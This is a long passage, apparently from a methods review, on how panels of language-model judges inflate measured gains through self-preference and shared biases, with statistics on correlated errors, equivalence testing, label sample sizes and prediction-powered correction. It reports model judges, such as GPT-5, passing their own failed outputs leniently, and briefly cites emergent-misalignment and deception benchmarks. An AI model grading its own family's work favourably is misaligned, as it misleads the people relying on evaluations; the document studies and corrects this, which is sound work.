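In the running example, the true gain was 18 points, but a judge from the generator's family measured 26 because its bonus grew by 8. Suppose the bonus that each judge from another family gives the student's text also grows, by 2. Then s is 2 and the related judge's u is 6.

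| Panel | Inflation (points) | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Related judge alone | 8 | 26 |
| Related judge and two outside judges | (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4 | 22 |
| Related judge and eight outside judges | (8 + 8 × 2) / 9 ≈ 2.7 | 20.7 |
| Two outside judges | 2 | 20 |

Dropping the related judge from the three-judge panel reduces the error more than adding six outside judges. The two remaining judges' scores are still 2 points too high, but because these judges agree with each other, comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error.

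Dividing by k also assumes that the outside judges have no errors of their own, which is rarely true. On HealthBench, the medical chat test, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points. Pombal and colleagues report the same measure for four other judges of GPT-5's answers, after removing each judge's average leniency: +1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, −0.4 for Qwen 3 235B, −3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick and −7.5 for Gemma 3 27B. An average of all five judges would underrate GPT-5 by 0.9 points. Without GPT-5, the panel would underrate it by 2.3 points.

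A judge that passes many failed outputs raises the scores of weak models most, because they fail more often, so strong models look underrated by comparison. This error, rather than the judges' preferences, probably accounts for most of the large negative figures. Excluding the related judge therefore works best when the remaining judges are accurate.

### Taking a vote

When each verdict is a yes or no, researchers often take the majority instead of the average. On a three-judge panel, the related judge then matters only when the two outside judges disagree. If each outside judge passes an answer that should fail with probability q, independently of the other, they disagree on such answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Only that fraction of the related judge's extra leniency affects the panel's verdict, compared with one third under averaging, whatever the value of q.

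If q is 5%, about a tenth of the private bias remains after voting. At 20%, 32% remains, about the same as with averaging. At 50%, half remains, so voting is worse than averaging. Voting therefore works well on clear cases but badly on borderline ones, such as an apology that is partly frank and partly evasive, and tests of dispositions produce many borderline cases.

Voting can also magnify a shared bias. If training raises every judge's false-pass rate from 40% to 60%, the average rises by 20 points, but the majority's rate rises by 30, from 35% to 65%. At low error rates, voting dampens the increase. A rise from 5% to 10% in each judge's rate moves the majority's rate only from 0.7% to 2.8%. These figures again assume independent errors. The more the judges' errors coincide, the more the panel behaves like a single judge.

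### The first panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized mixed panels. It replaced GPT-4 as the judge with three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel voted on whether answers to factual questions were right. For open-ended requests, it averaged the judges' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no majority.

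The panel agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did on all three sets of simple factual questions, at less than a seventh of the cost. On questions that need several steps, judges and humans differed in the accuracy they reported for each model. These differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one of the two test sets, each model that also served as a judge gave itself a more generous score than any other judge did.

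This is good evidence that a panel reduces errors peculiar to one judge. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the judges could see the correct answer and only had to check whether the response contained it. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its instructions. On one dataset, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with humans from 0.63 to 0.73 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.76 for the panel.

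### What a five-family vote leaves behind

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel on the programming problems where GPT-5 had graded its own failures leniently. Five judges from five families voted on whether each program passed each test. The table compares each model's self-preference ratio with the same ratio calculated from the panel's votes.

| Writer of the program | Tests its programs passed | Ratio when it judged itself | Ratio under the panel |
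|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-5's ratio fell by four fifths, but the panel still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have voted to pass each of these failures. The panel's ratios also closely follow the models' programming ability, which suggests that much of the remaining gap exists because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, not because the judges favour GPT-5.

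The fall from 20.2 to 4.2 also overstates the improvement. GPT-5 alone passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, and the other four judges were less accurate. If the five judges' errors were independent, the panel would pass about 8% of those tests, based on the judges' individual rates. A ratio of 4.2 would then mean that the panel passed about a third of GPT-5's own failed tests, only slightly below the 38% that GPT-5 passed alone. The ratio would have fallen mainly because the panel was more lenient than GPT-5 towards unrelated models.

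A mixed panel may remove enough of the bias for a league table. The average unrelated model failed about five times as many tests as GPT-5, so wrongly passing 8% of its failures raises its score slightly more than wrongly passing a third of GPT-5's failures raises GPT-5's score. On this rough estimate, GPT-5's net advantage of 1.8 points disappears. But the panel gives almost no help to a developer who wants to find GPT-5's faults.

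On IFEval, the test of simple instructions, the vote produced no statistically significant change for any of the five. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but the model had failed only 32 criteria, too few to measure a change of that size.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that including accurate judges matters most for reducing self-preference, and that the number of families matters less. Their regression does not test this, because they modelled the average of the members' individual ratios for all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, not the ratio that a vote by those members would produce. More accurate panels had higher average ratios, meaning more self-preference, as GPT-5's record on code would suggest. Accurate judges may well still improve a panel's vote.

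Their check for shared mistakes is more useful. They took the criteria that all twelve models had failed, so any pass was a mistake, and measured how much the five judges agreed, beyond chance, on which ones to pass. Agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on the programs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges were therefore partly making the same mistakes, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

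### Changing who sits on the panel

Changing the judges can change which of two answers wins. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each of their four model families as the standard. With panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from that standard (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the standard panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

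A changed outcome may still be correct, and some changes have causes other than family preference. A panel with only a Gemma judge disagreed with the standard in 58.3% of cases, the highest rate for any single family. But Awuni and colleagues estimate that this judge chose the first answer about 88% of the time, so most of its disagreement probably comes from the order of the answers.

The balanced panel suits a contest between two models because each candidate has one judge from its own family, and the two biases roughly cancel. They don't cancel in a study that compares one student model before and after training. If Claude wrote the training data, a Claude judge raises the student's score after training, and no other judge has a matching bias that lowers it. A balanced panel is right for ranking models, but a study of disposition transfer should exclude judges from the same family as the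 model that wrote the training data.

A balanced panel also hides any bias that all its judges share. If all four judges overrate Qwen's style by the same amount, Awuni and colleagues' model includes that amount in its estimate of Qwen's strength.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The usual argument for larger panels goes back to Condorcet, who showed that if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far model judges are from that ideal.

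Kohli had nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items, averaged 0.391 across all pairings of judges.

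A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For Kohli's panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. The correlations in this panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method without that assumption gave 2.16.

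The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires the human labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

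Using judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. Error correlations were only 0.047 higher between two judges from the same family than between two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes.

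Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes even where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also found 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, a task closer to the work of a grading panel.

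### Repeated and mixed juries

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reached a similar conclusion about juries. They first asked one judge the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority answer. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen 3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

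Yang, Hou and Yang's ρ is the correlation between errors in repeated samples from one judge, so it is not interchangeable with Kohli's figure for different judges. It was at least 0.94 for the Qwen judges and about 0.7 for those from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Yang, Hou and Yang use ρ to model majority votes and do not calculate effective votes, but the formula above would apply to their repeated samples. At ρ = 0.95, five votes from one judge count as 1.04 effective votes.

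They also combined judges from different families, and those juries were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. They don't report how much less accurate, so the finding supports the direction of Kohli's result but not its size. All the judges had the same instructions, and a flaw in those could lead them to the same mistake.

### Less noise is not less bias

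The effective number of votes measures how much a panel reduces random error. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has variance σ²/k · (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which equals σ² divided by the effective votes. Nine independent judges would cut the typical random error to a third of a single judge's, but nine judges with only 2.18 effective votes cut it to about two thirds.

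This number does not measure protection from a shared bias. A correlation depends only on how the judges' errors vary around their averages, so shifting every judge's average equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose three judges each give the trained student 2 points too many on average, but overrate different answers. Their errors could be uncorrelated, and the formula would then give three full votes, but the gain measured by the panel would still be 2 points too high. Conversely, judges whose errors are correlated because they misgrade the same difficult answers may not favour the student at all.

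Kohli's result removes the main reason for assuming that judges from different developers won't share a bias, but it does not mean that a panel leaves most self-preference in place. The judges shared at least one tendency. When all nine were wrong, just over half of their errors were false reports of a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the items. Adding more judges with the same tendency would not have corrected those errors.

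### The case for choosing judges well

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) is more optimistic about mixed panels. It describes a system in which a pool of models write a test, answer it and grade one another, without human labels. The paper argues that a panel's composition matters more than its size, and that judges should come from different developers.

Apartsin and Aperstein's best evidence that a panel can cancel out bias concerns answer length. GPT-3.5 tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18), while the small open model SmolLM2 tended to give them higher ones (+0.23). A panel is meant to cancel opposing biases like these, and across the four judges the correlation was only 0.01. The two researchers acknowledge, though, that the judges that penalised length were the more capable models as well as the ones from OpenAI, so the difference may not come from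 having different developers.

They also looked for self-preference in GPT-4o-mini, which served as both judge and candidate in three specialist subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored its own answers 0.04 higher than the outside judges did in clinical reasoning and 0.04 lower in the other two subjects. Leaving out judges from each candidate's model family changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016. These effects are small for ranking models, but each subject had only 40 questions, and a difference of 0.04, or 4 points out of 100, would matter in a study trying to detect a gain of a few points.

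The evidence that size can hurt comes from agreement between judges. Two judges had a reliability of 0.70, which fell to 0.45 with a third and 0.40 with a fourth. Apartsin and Aperstein predict reliability with a formula that resembles Kohli's:

Reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' scores, and a higher r improves the result. In Kohli's formula, a higher correlation between errors makes the result worse. Both formulas are valid for their own purposes, but judges' scores can be correlated because the judges all recognise quality or because they all like the same irrelevant feature. Both kinds of correlation raise this measure of reliability, so two judges with the same bias would appear to be a very reliable panel.

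The same problem limits Apartsin and Aperstein's method for weighting judges, which gives more influence to those that agree with the rest. The method works very well when judges' faults are unrelated. When they added three broken judges to a panel of four, the correlation between the plain average and the true scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126, and weighting raised it back to 0.228. But when five judges with the same error were combined with four competent ones, the method gave all the weight to the five and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein rely on using judges from different developers to prevent this, but Kohli's cross-family correlations make that assumption hard to defend.

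### Pulling judges towards agreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjust each judge's verdicts to bring them closer to the group's. Ten models compared answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produced a chess-style rating for every model. A small neural network then changed how much each comparison moved the ratings. Its inputs included how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own answer to the same question, a possible sign of self-preference. Zhang and colleagues trained the network, without human labels, to move the judges' ratings towards the average of all ten.

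On 100 new questions, the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.812. The average of the ten judges' unadjusted ratings had a higher correlation with human ratings, at 0.89. The method therefore seems most useful for correcting a single judge, and a team that can run the whole panel may do as well by averaging. These correlations are based on only ten rated models, so small differences mean little.

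Zhang and colleagues then removed the inputs about the judge's own answer. The judges agreed slightly more than before, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no adjustment. The authors call this a "false consensus". They also warn that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share and may make an unusually good judge less accurate.

Suppose the running example had a fourth judge that gives no bonus for the generator's manner and correctly measures a gain of 18, while the others measure 26, 20 and 20. The average is 21. Adjusting every judge's result to 21 makes the related judge more accurate but puts the only correct one off by 3 points. It also removes the 8-point disagreement that might have led the researchers to suspect inflation.

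Dropping contested criteria carries a similar risk. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. But in a test of honesty or care, those may be the criteria that require the most judgement, so dropping them would narrow what the test measures.

### Why different families like the same things

Models from separate developers may have trained on similar data or on one another's outputs, and Pombal and colleagues suggest that most models are related to some degree. The preference-leakage experiments showed that a judge's influence can persist after passing through another model. An outside judge that learned from Claude's text could favour a Claude-trained student for some of the same reasons a Claude judge would.

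Judges could also agree without copying one another. Developers train chat models to be clear, polite and careful, and a student model that learns this style may score well with all of them. Kohli cites two studies consistent with this explanation. Kim and colleagues found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time, and Jiang and colleagues found strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests both within and across families. Neither study shows which part of training causes the similarity.

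Some of the judges' shared preferences may be justified. If judges from every family prefer a student that admits its mistake in the first sentence, that student's answer may be better. A panel's scores cannot show whether its members all recognise a real merit or all overrate a mannerism.

A judge from another model family may even be more biased than a related one. When student models of GPT-4o and Llama competed in the preference-leakage study, the Llama judge overrated GPT-4o's student by more than GPT-4o did. Excluding GPT-4o as the related judge would therefore move the result further from the human verdict than averaging the two judges would. The sample was small, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if related judges were more biased, which is the assumption behind excluding them.

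## How can one test whether a panel has removed the inflation?

In the running example, the student's true gain was 18 points and a judge from the generator's family reported 26. A panel of that judge and two outside judges reported 22. The drop from 26 to 22 shows only that the outside judges reported a smaller gain than the related one. A team that doesn't know the true gain can't tell whether 22 is still too high.

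Agreement among the judges doesn't show that a panel has removed the inflation either. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared scores from five model judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with ratings from three people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, two judges' scores correlated at 0.356 on average, almost the same as two people's (0.357), but a judge's and a person's correlated at only 0.207. The judges shared a standard that differed from the human one. The gap was much smaller for task quality, where the constraints are verifiable.

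Averaging judges' scores helped up to a point. For language, after conversion from angles to correlations, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the mean of two human raters, and a panel of five at about 0.38. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of such judges would reach about 0.40, while one human rater reached 0.43. The gap between 0.40 and 0.43 is small and depends on the extrapolation, but most of the benefit clearly came from the first few judges.

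A test that uses the panel itself as the standard cannot detect favouritism that all the members share, because it measures bias as distance from the panel. This is why GPT-5's self-preference on HealthBench looked larger once Pombal and colleagues removed the GPT models from the reference.

### The quantity to measure

A real test needs labels from outside the panel, either from people or from a program, on the same transcripts that the panel graded. Let P be the panel's pass rate and H the pass rate according to those labels, with 0 for before training and 1 for after:

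Residual inflation = (P₁ − P₀) − (H₁ − H₀) = (P₁ − H₁) − (P₀ − H₀)

The residual inflation is the panel's gain minus the labelled gain, which equals the change in the panel's error from before training to after, so constant leniency cancels out. For example, if people pass 40% of the transcripts before training and 58% after, while the panel passes 42% and then 64%, the panel's error grows from 2 points to 6, and the residual inflation is 4 points.

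A value near zero means the panel measured this gain correctly on average. The panel may still reward style, because the effect of leniency on yes/no verdicts can offset a style bonus. The two errors might not cancel on another test with different pass rates.

The labelled transcripts should be a random sample that includes cases where the judges were unanimous, because shared errors are hardest to see there. Labellers should see the transcripts from both stages in mixed order, without knowing which stage each came from.

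Residual inflation measures the size of the problem but not its cause. The next five designs help find the cause, and most of them also need some outside labels.

### Crossing generators with judges

Researchers train two copies of one student to show the same disposition, using text from a different generator for each. Judges from both generators' families then grade both students before and after training. Suppose Alder and Cedar are the generators, Birch is the student, and the gains come out like this:

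| Grader | Gain after training on Alder text | Gain after training on Cedar text |
|---|---|---|
| Alder judge | 26 | 20 |
| Cedar judge | 20 | 24 |
| Human labels | 18 | 18 |

The relevant comparison, (26 − 20) − (20 − 24) = 10, measures the two judges' combined extra favour for students trained on their own family's text. If one student had really improved more than the other, that difference would cancel out, as in the column contrast.

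The 10 points do not include the 2 points that both judges add to both students, which are visible only from the human row. Averaging the two judges gives gains of 23 and 22, which are 5 and 4 points too high even though they are close to each other.

As with the preference-leakage scores, a result near zero could mean that neither judge favours its own family's students or that both judges favour the same style. Human labels on a sample of each student's outputs would show which explanation is correct.

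### A student that learns only the style

A control student can reveal the style bonus directly. The generator writes the same number of conversations in the same style, but on subjects that never require the disposition. For a study of admitting mistakes, these could be conversations about recipes or travel. The control student trains on them and takes the same tests as the main student.

If the control's conduct hasn't changed, any rise in its score comes from style. For example, if the panel's score rises by 4 points for the control and 22 for the main student, about 18 points remain for the disposition itself. But ordinary conversations can also teach good conduct, since a generator that admits mistakes may do so while discussing recipes. Some of the control's transcripts therefore need labels too, or the subtraction could remove a real improvement.

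If the control's score doesn't rise, the panel isn't raising scores for the generator's general style. It may still raise the main student's score for phrases that appeared only in the disposition data, such as a frank-sounding opening to an apology.

The closest published example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 13 datasets that cause this. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the prompts and the act of fine-tuning were not the cause. Domingues and colleagues didn't design these controls to detect a judge's preference for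 its own model family, but a transfer study could adapt them by having the generator write both sets of answers.

### Varying the share of family text

If resemblance to the judge's family causes the inflation, the inflation should increase as more of the training text comes from that family. To test this, researchers keep the number of training conversations fixed and have the generator write 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of them. People or an unrelated model write the rest, and every conversation demonstrates the disposition.

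The comparison across these students should use residual inflation, because the true gain may also change with the source of the text. If residual inflation rises with the generator's share of the text, the generator's text is contributing to it. If it is equally large when that share is 0%, the panel is rewarding something else, perhaps vocabulary that anyone would use to demonstrate the disposition.

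Without the student at 0%, a flat result would prove little, which was the weakness of the dose test on dental coaching.

### Rewriting the answers in a neutral style

Another approach is to remove the style after training. A model unrelated to the generator or the judges rewrites the student's answers from both stages in one plain style, and the panel grades them again. If the measured gain falls from 22 points to 19, 3 points depended on the wording.

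Those 3 points could still be a real gain, because wording can be part of the disposition, so people need to label both the original and rewritten outputs. If the gain measured from the human labels also falls by 3 points, the rewriter changed the conduct as well as the style. If the panel's gain doesn't change after rewriting, wording is probably not the cause of any inflation, but the panel and the student may still share a mistaken standard.

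The choice of rewriter matters. When the judge itself paraphrased the answers in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, it recognised its own more often and also chose them more often when they were worse. Mahbub and Feng had expected the paraphrasing to remove the remaining clues to authorship. They concluded that once the surface clues are gone, agreement with the answer's content becomes the main source of the preference.

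### Leaving out one family at a time

The easiest check is to recompute the panel's gain with each judge left out in turn, using verdicts the team already has. In the running example, the gain of 22 falls to 20 without the related judge and rises to 23 without either of the others, so the related judge is the outlier.

If the result barely changes whichever model family is left out of the panel, no single family is responsible for the measured gain. All of them could still be inflating it equally, so this check is worth running every time but can't replace labels from outside the panel.

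### No significant difference is not enough

Suppose a team labels 200 transcripts from each stage, and the panel and the labels disagree on 15% of them. If the true residual inflation is 4 points, an ordinary significance test will fail to detect it more than 80% of the time, so a report of "no significant inflation" would mostly reflect the small sample.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a guide for researchers in the life sciences, describes treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference as a persistent error. Such a result means only that the data did not establish a difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a non-significant test for a difference.

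The same problem arises with model judges. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge scored GPT-assisted work 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and Claude-assisted work 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.07), but that p-value implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.34, which is hardly evidence of equal treatment. DeShong and colleagues are more careful when they compare judges, labelling a non-significant result "no difference detected, not evidence of equivalence".

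Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the panel has removed the inflation. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest error they are willing to ignore. They then assume that the residual inflation is at least that large, in either direction, and check whether the data rule this out. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, as *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains.

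With a margin of 5 points, the possible results include these:

| 90% interval for residual inflation | Different from zero? | Within the margin? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | No | Yes | Any inflation is negligible |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes | Inflation remains, but it is small |
| −2 to +7 | No | No | The sample is too small to decide |
| +6 to +10 | Yes | No | The panel has not removed the inflation |

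*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes this test for the gap between an effect estimated from model responses and the same effect estimated from people. That gap has the same form as residual inflation.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses equivalence testing in a study of judge bias. Three people rated each of 250 pairs of answers meant to be equal in quality, using a five-point scale on which 3 meant equal. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3, and equivalence tests showed that all eight were within 0.30 points of it, a margin set in advance. That margin is 7.5% of the scale's range, which may be fine for that purpose. In a transfer study, however, a panel could pass with a margin of 7.5 points while keeping nearly all of the 8 points that the related judge added.

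Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the results, or they can pick one that the panel passes. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, advises a margin smaller than the smallest benefit the standard drug is likely to have over a placebo. By analogy, the margin here should be well below the lower confidence limit of the gain the researchers want to claim. A margin of five points is reasonable for a gain of 18 points, but if the gain is 6 points, it would allow up to five of them to be inflation.

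*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets the margin as a fraction of the usual difference between human annotators. This suits the paper's question of whether a model can stand in for an annotator. It would be a poor rule for testing inflation, because a team with less consistent raters would get a wider margin.

### How many transcripts need labels

For each transcript, the panel's verdict minus the human label is 1, 0 or −1. If the two disagree on a share d of the transcripts, and about equally in both directions, this difference has a variance of d. With n labelled transcripts before training and another n after, the variance of the estimated residual inflation is 2d/n. The number of transcripts for each stage is then:

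n = 2d · (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing when no inflation remains, allowing for the test to fail at either end of the margin. With 15% disagreement and a 5-point margin, n is 2 × 0.15 × 8.56 / 0.05², or about 1,030.

| Panel–human disagreement | Labels per stage, 5-point margin | Labels per stage, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
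| 10% | 690 | 1,910 |
| 15% | 1,030 | 2,860 |
| 25% | 1,720 | 4,760 |

The totals are twice these figures, and each disposition needs its own sample. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The true residual is zero. If it is really 2 points, only 3 points separate it from the edge of a 5-point margin, and the number rises from 1,030 to about 2,100.
- The rate of disagreement is the same before and after training.
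- The transcripts are independent. Ten answers to one prompt contain less information than answers to ten prompts. Using the same prompts at both stages can help, though. If the panel's errors on a prompt correlate at 0.3 between the stages, about 720 labels per stage are enough.
- The panel and the people grade the same transcripts. If they graded separate sets of equal size, each set would need about 3,300 transcripts per stage.
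- The labels are correct.

A team that only wants to rule out an overstated gain can run just one of the two one-sided tests, which takes about 750 labels per stage. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a study of when a model can replace a human annotator, similarly found in simulations that showing a model is equivalent to human annotators took substantially more items than showing it is no worse.

### When the human labels are wrong

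Random mistakes by human raters can make an accurate panel look inflated. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of transcripts, both when the student passed and when it failed. These errors pull both pass rates towards 50% and shrink the measured gain to 90% of its true size, so a true gain of 18 points appears as 16.2. A perfect panel would report 18 and so seem to have 1.8 points of inflation. With 10% mislabelled, it would seem to have 3.6 points, most of a 5-point margin.

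If the raters share the panel's taste, the panel's inflation will look smaller than it is. For example, if both like the student's new manner, the raters might score it 3 points too high after training and the panel 4 points too high. The panel would then appear to have only 1 point of inflation. Hiding which stage a transcript came from doesn't prevent this, because the raters can still see the manner in the text.

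The simulations in *AltRA-Test* show two more problems. When the annotators belonged to two groups with different views, the test favoured a model that labelled like the larger group. A model that was better than the annotators passed only 3% of the time when the test required equivalence, compared with 98.4% when the model only had to be no worse. A panel can therefore fail an equivalence test because it is more accurate than the annotators.

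When several people label each transcript and discuss their disagreements, they make fewer random mistakes, but any preferences they share can still bias the labels. Program-checked labels avoid this problem, but a panel that judges checkable acts accurately may still inflate scores for tone or frankness.

### Correcting the gain instead

A team that can't afford a thousand labels per stage can use a smaller sample to correct the panel's result. Prediction-powered inference combines many transcripts that only the judges have graded with a small random sample that people have also labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse this estimate of a pass rate:

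Corrected rate = judges' pass rate on the unlabelled transcripts − average of (judges' verdict − human label) on the labelled sample

A team can do this separately for each stage and subtract. The corrected gain is then the panel's gain minus the estimated residual inflation. This works even if the panel is biased, as long as the labels are correct and the sample is random.

In the running example, suppose the panel grades 10,000 transcripts from each stage and people label another 300. The gain is 22 points by the panel's grades, and the residual estimated from the labelled sample is 4 points. The corrected gain is therefore 18 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.3 points. The 300 labels alone would give a margin of 7.9 points, so the panel adds some precision, but the number of labels still limits how precise the estimate can be. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judges' verdicts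 less weight when they predict the labels poorly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction from epidemiology. It estimates how often the judge passes true successes (q₁) and fails true failures (q₀), and then solves for the true rate:

Corrected rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this estimate is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. A transfer study has a worse problem if q₀ and q₁ are estimated only once, on transcripts from before training, and used for both stages. That assumes training didn't change the judge's errors, which is what the study is meant to test.

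In the earlier example, the judge passed 20% of failures before training and 35% after, and the measured gain was 20.7 points instead of 18. Correcting both measured rates with the error rates from before training gives 40% and 65.9%, a gain of 25.9 points, which nearly triples the error. The formula gives the right answer when each stage is corrected with its own error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. The judge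 was so poor at grading Gemma's biology answers that no correction worked well.

The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Again, a non-significant difference in judge quality did not guarantee that a shared correction would be accurate. A student model before and after training counts as two models here, and each needs its own labels.

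Teams may also want to use fewer labels by concentrating them on transcripts where the judges disagree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume the selection doesn't depend on earlier verdicts, although newer versions allow it to.

### A permutation test on medical answers

Two recent papers tested for family bias. Mukherjee and colleagues used health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, each answered by Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M. They calculated how far each judge scored an answer above or below its average for the three answers to that question. They subtracted the same figure for the human ratings, then the average result for judges outside the answering model's family. The remainder is the extra score that judges give their own family.

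The paper estimated what chance alone would produce by randomly reassigning the judges to families 20,000 times. The extra favour was 0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama, with p-values from 0.58 to 0.95. These small estimates are good evidence against strong favouritism by any one family. But the paper gives no interval or margin, so it failed to find a difference but did not test for equivalence.

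The human ratings don't affect the final numbers, provided every judge scored every answer. The human figure for an answer is the same for every judge, so it appears in both the family's result and the other judges' result, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The final numbers therefore can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. Stopping before the last subtraction would keep the human ratings in the result and show which model's answers the judges as a group overrated.

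### Choosing judges for a misalignment benchmark

Domingues and colleagues chose the judges for their benchmark by comparing candidates with human labels on 425 responses. They excluded any model that was also being tested and selected Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, which come from different families. The two judges agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with the human labels was only 0.59 and 0.60. On deception, the behaviour closest to a disposition such as honesty, their agreement with the human labels was 0.44 and 0.36.

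These figures aren't fully comparable, because the human-labelled set was built to include many difficult cases. Adjusting for this in part of the set lowered the agreement with humans further, but left the statistical equivalent of about 35 responses, too few for a firm conclusion.

The Llama judge was related to several of the models that had written the labelled responses, so Domingues and colleagues checked whether this had inflated its agreement with the human labels. Its agreement was 0.103 lower on responses from outside the most common family. The drop was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.290 and 0.283 for two other candidate judges. They found no clear evidence of inflation. That conclusion is fair, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Agreement is also an indirect measure, since it counts harsh and lenient mistakes alike.

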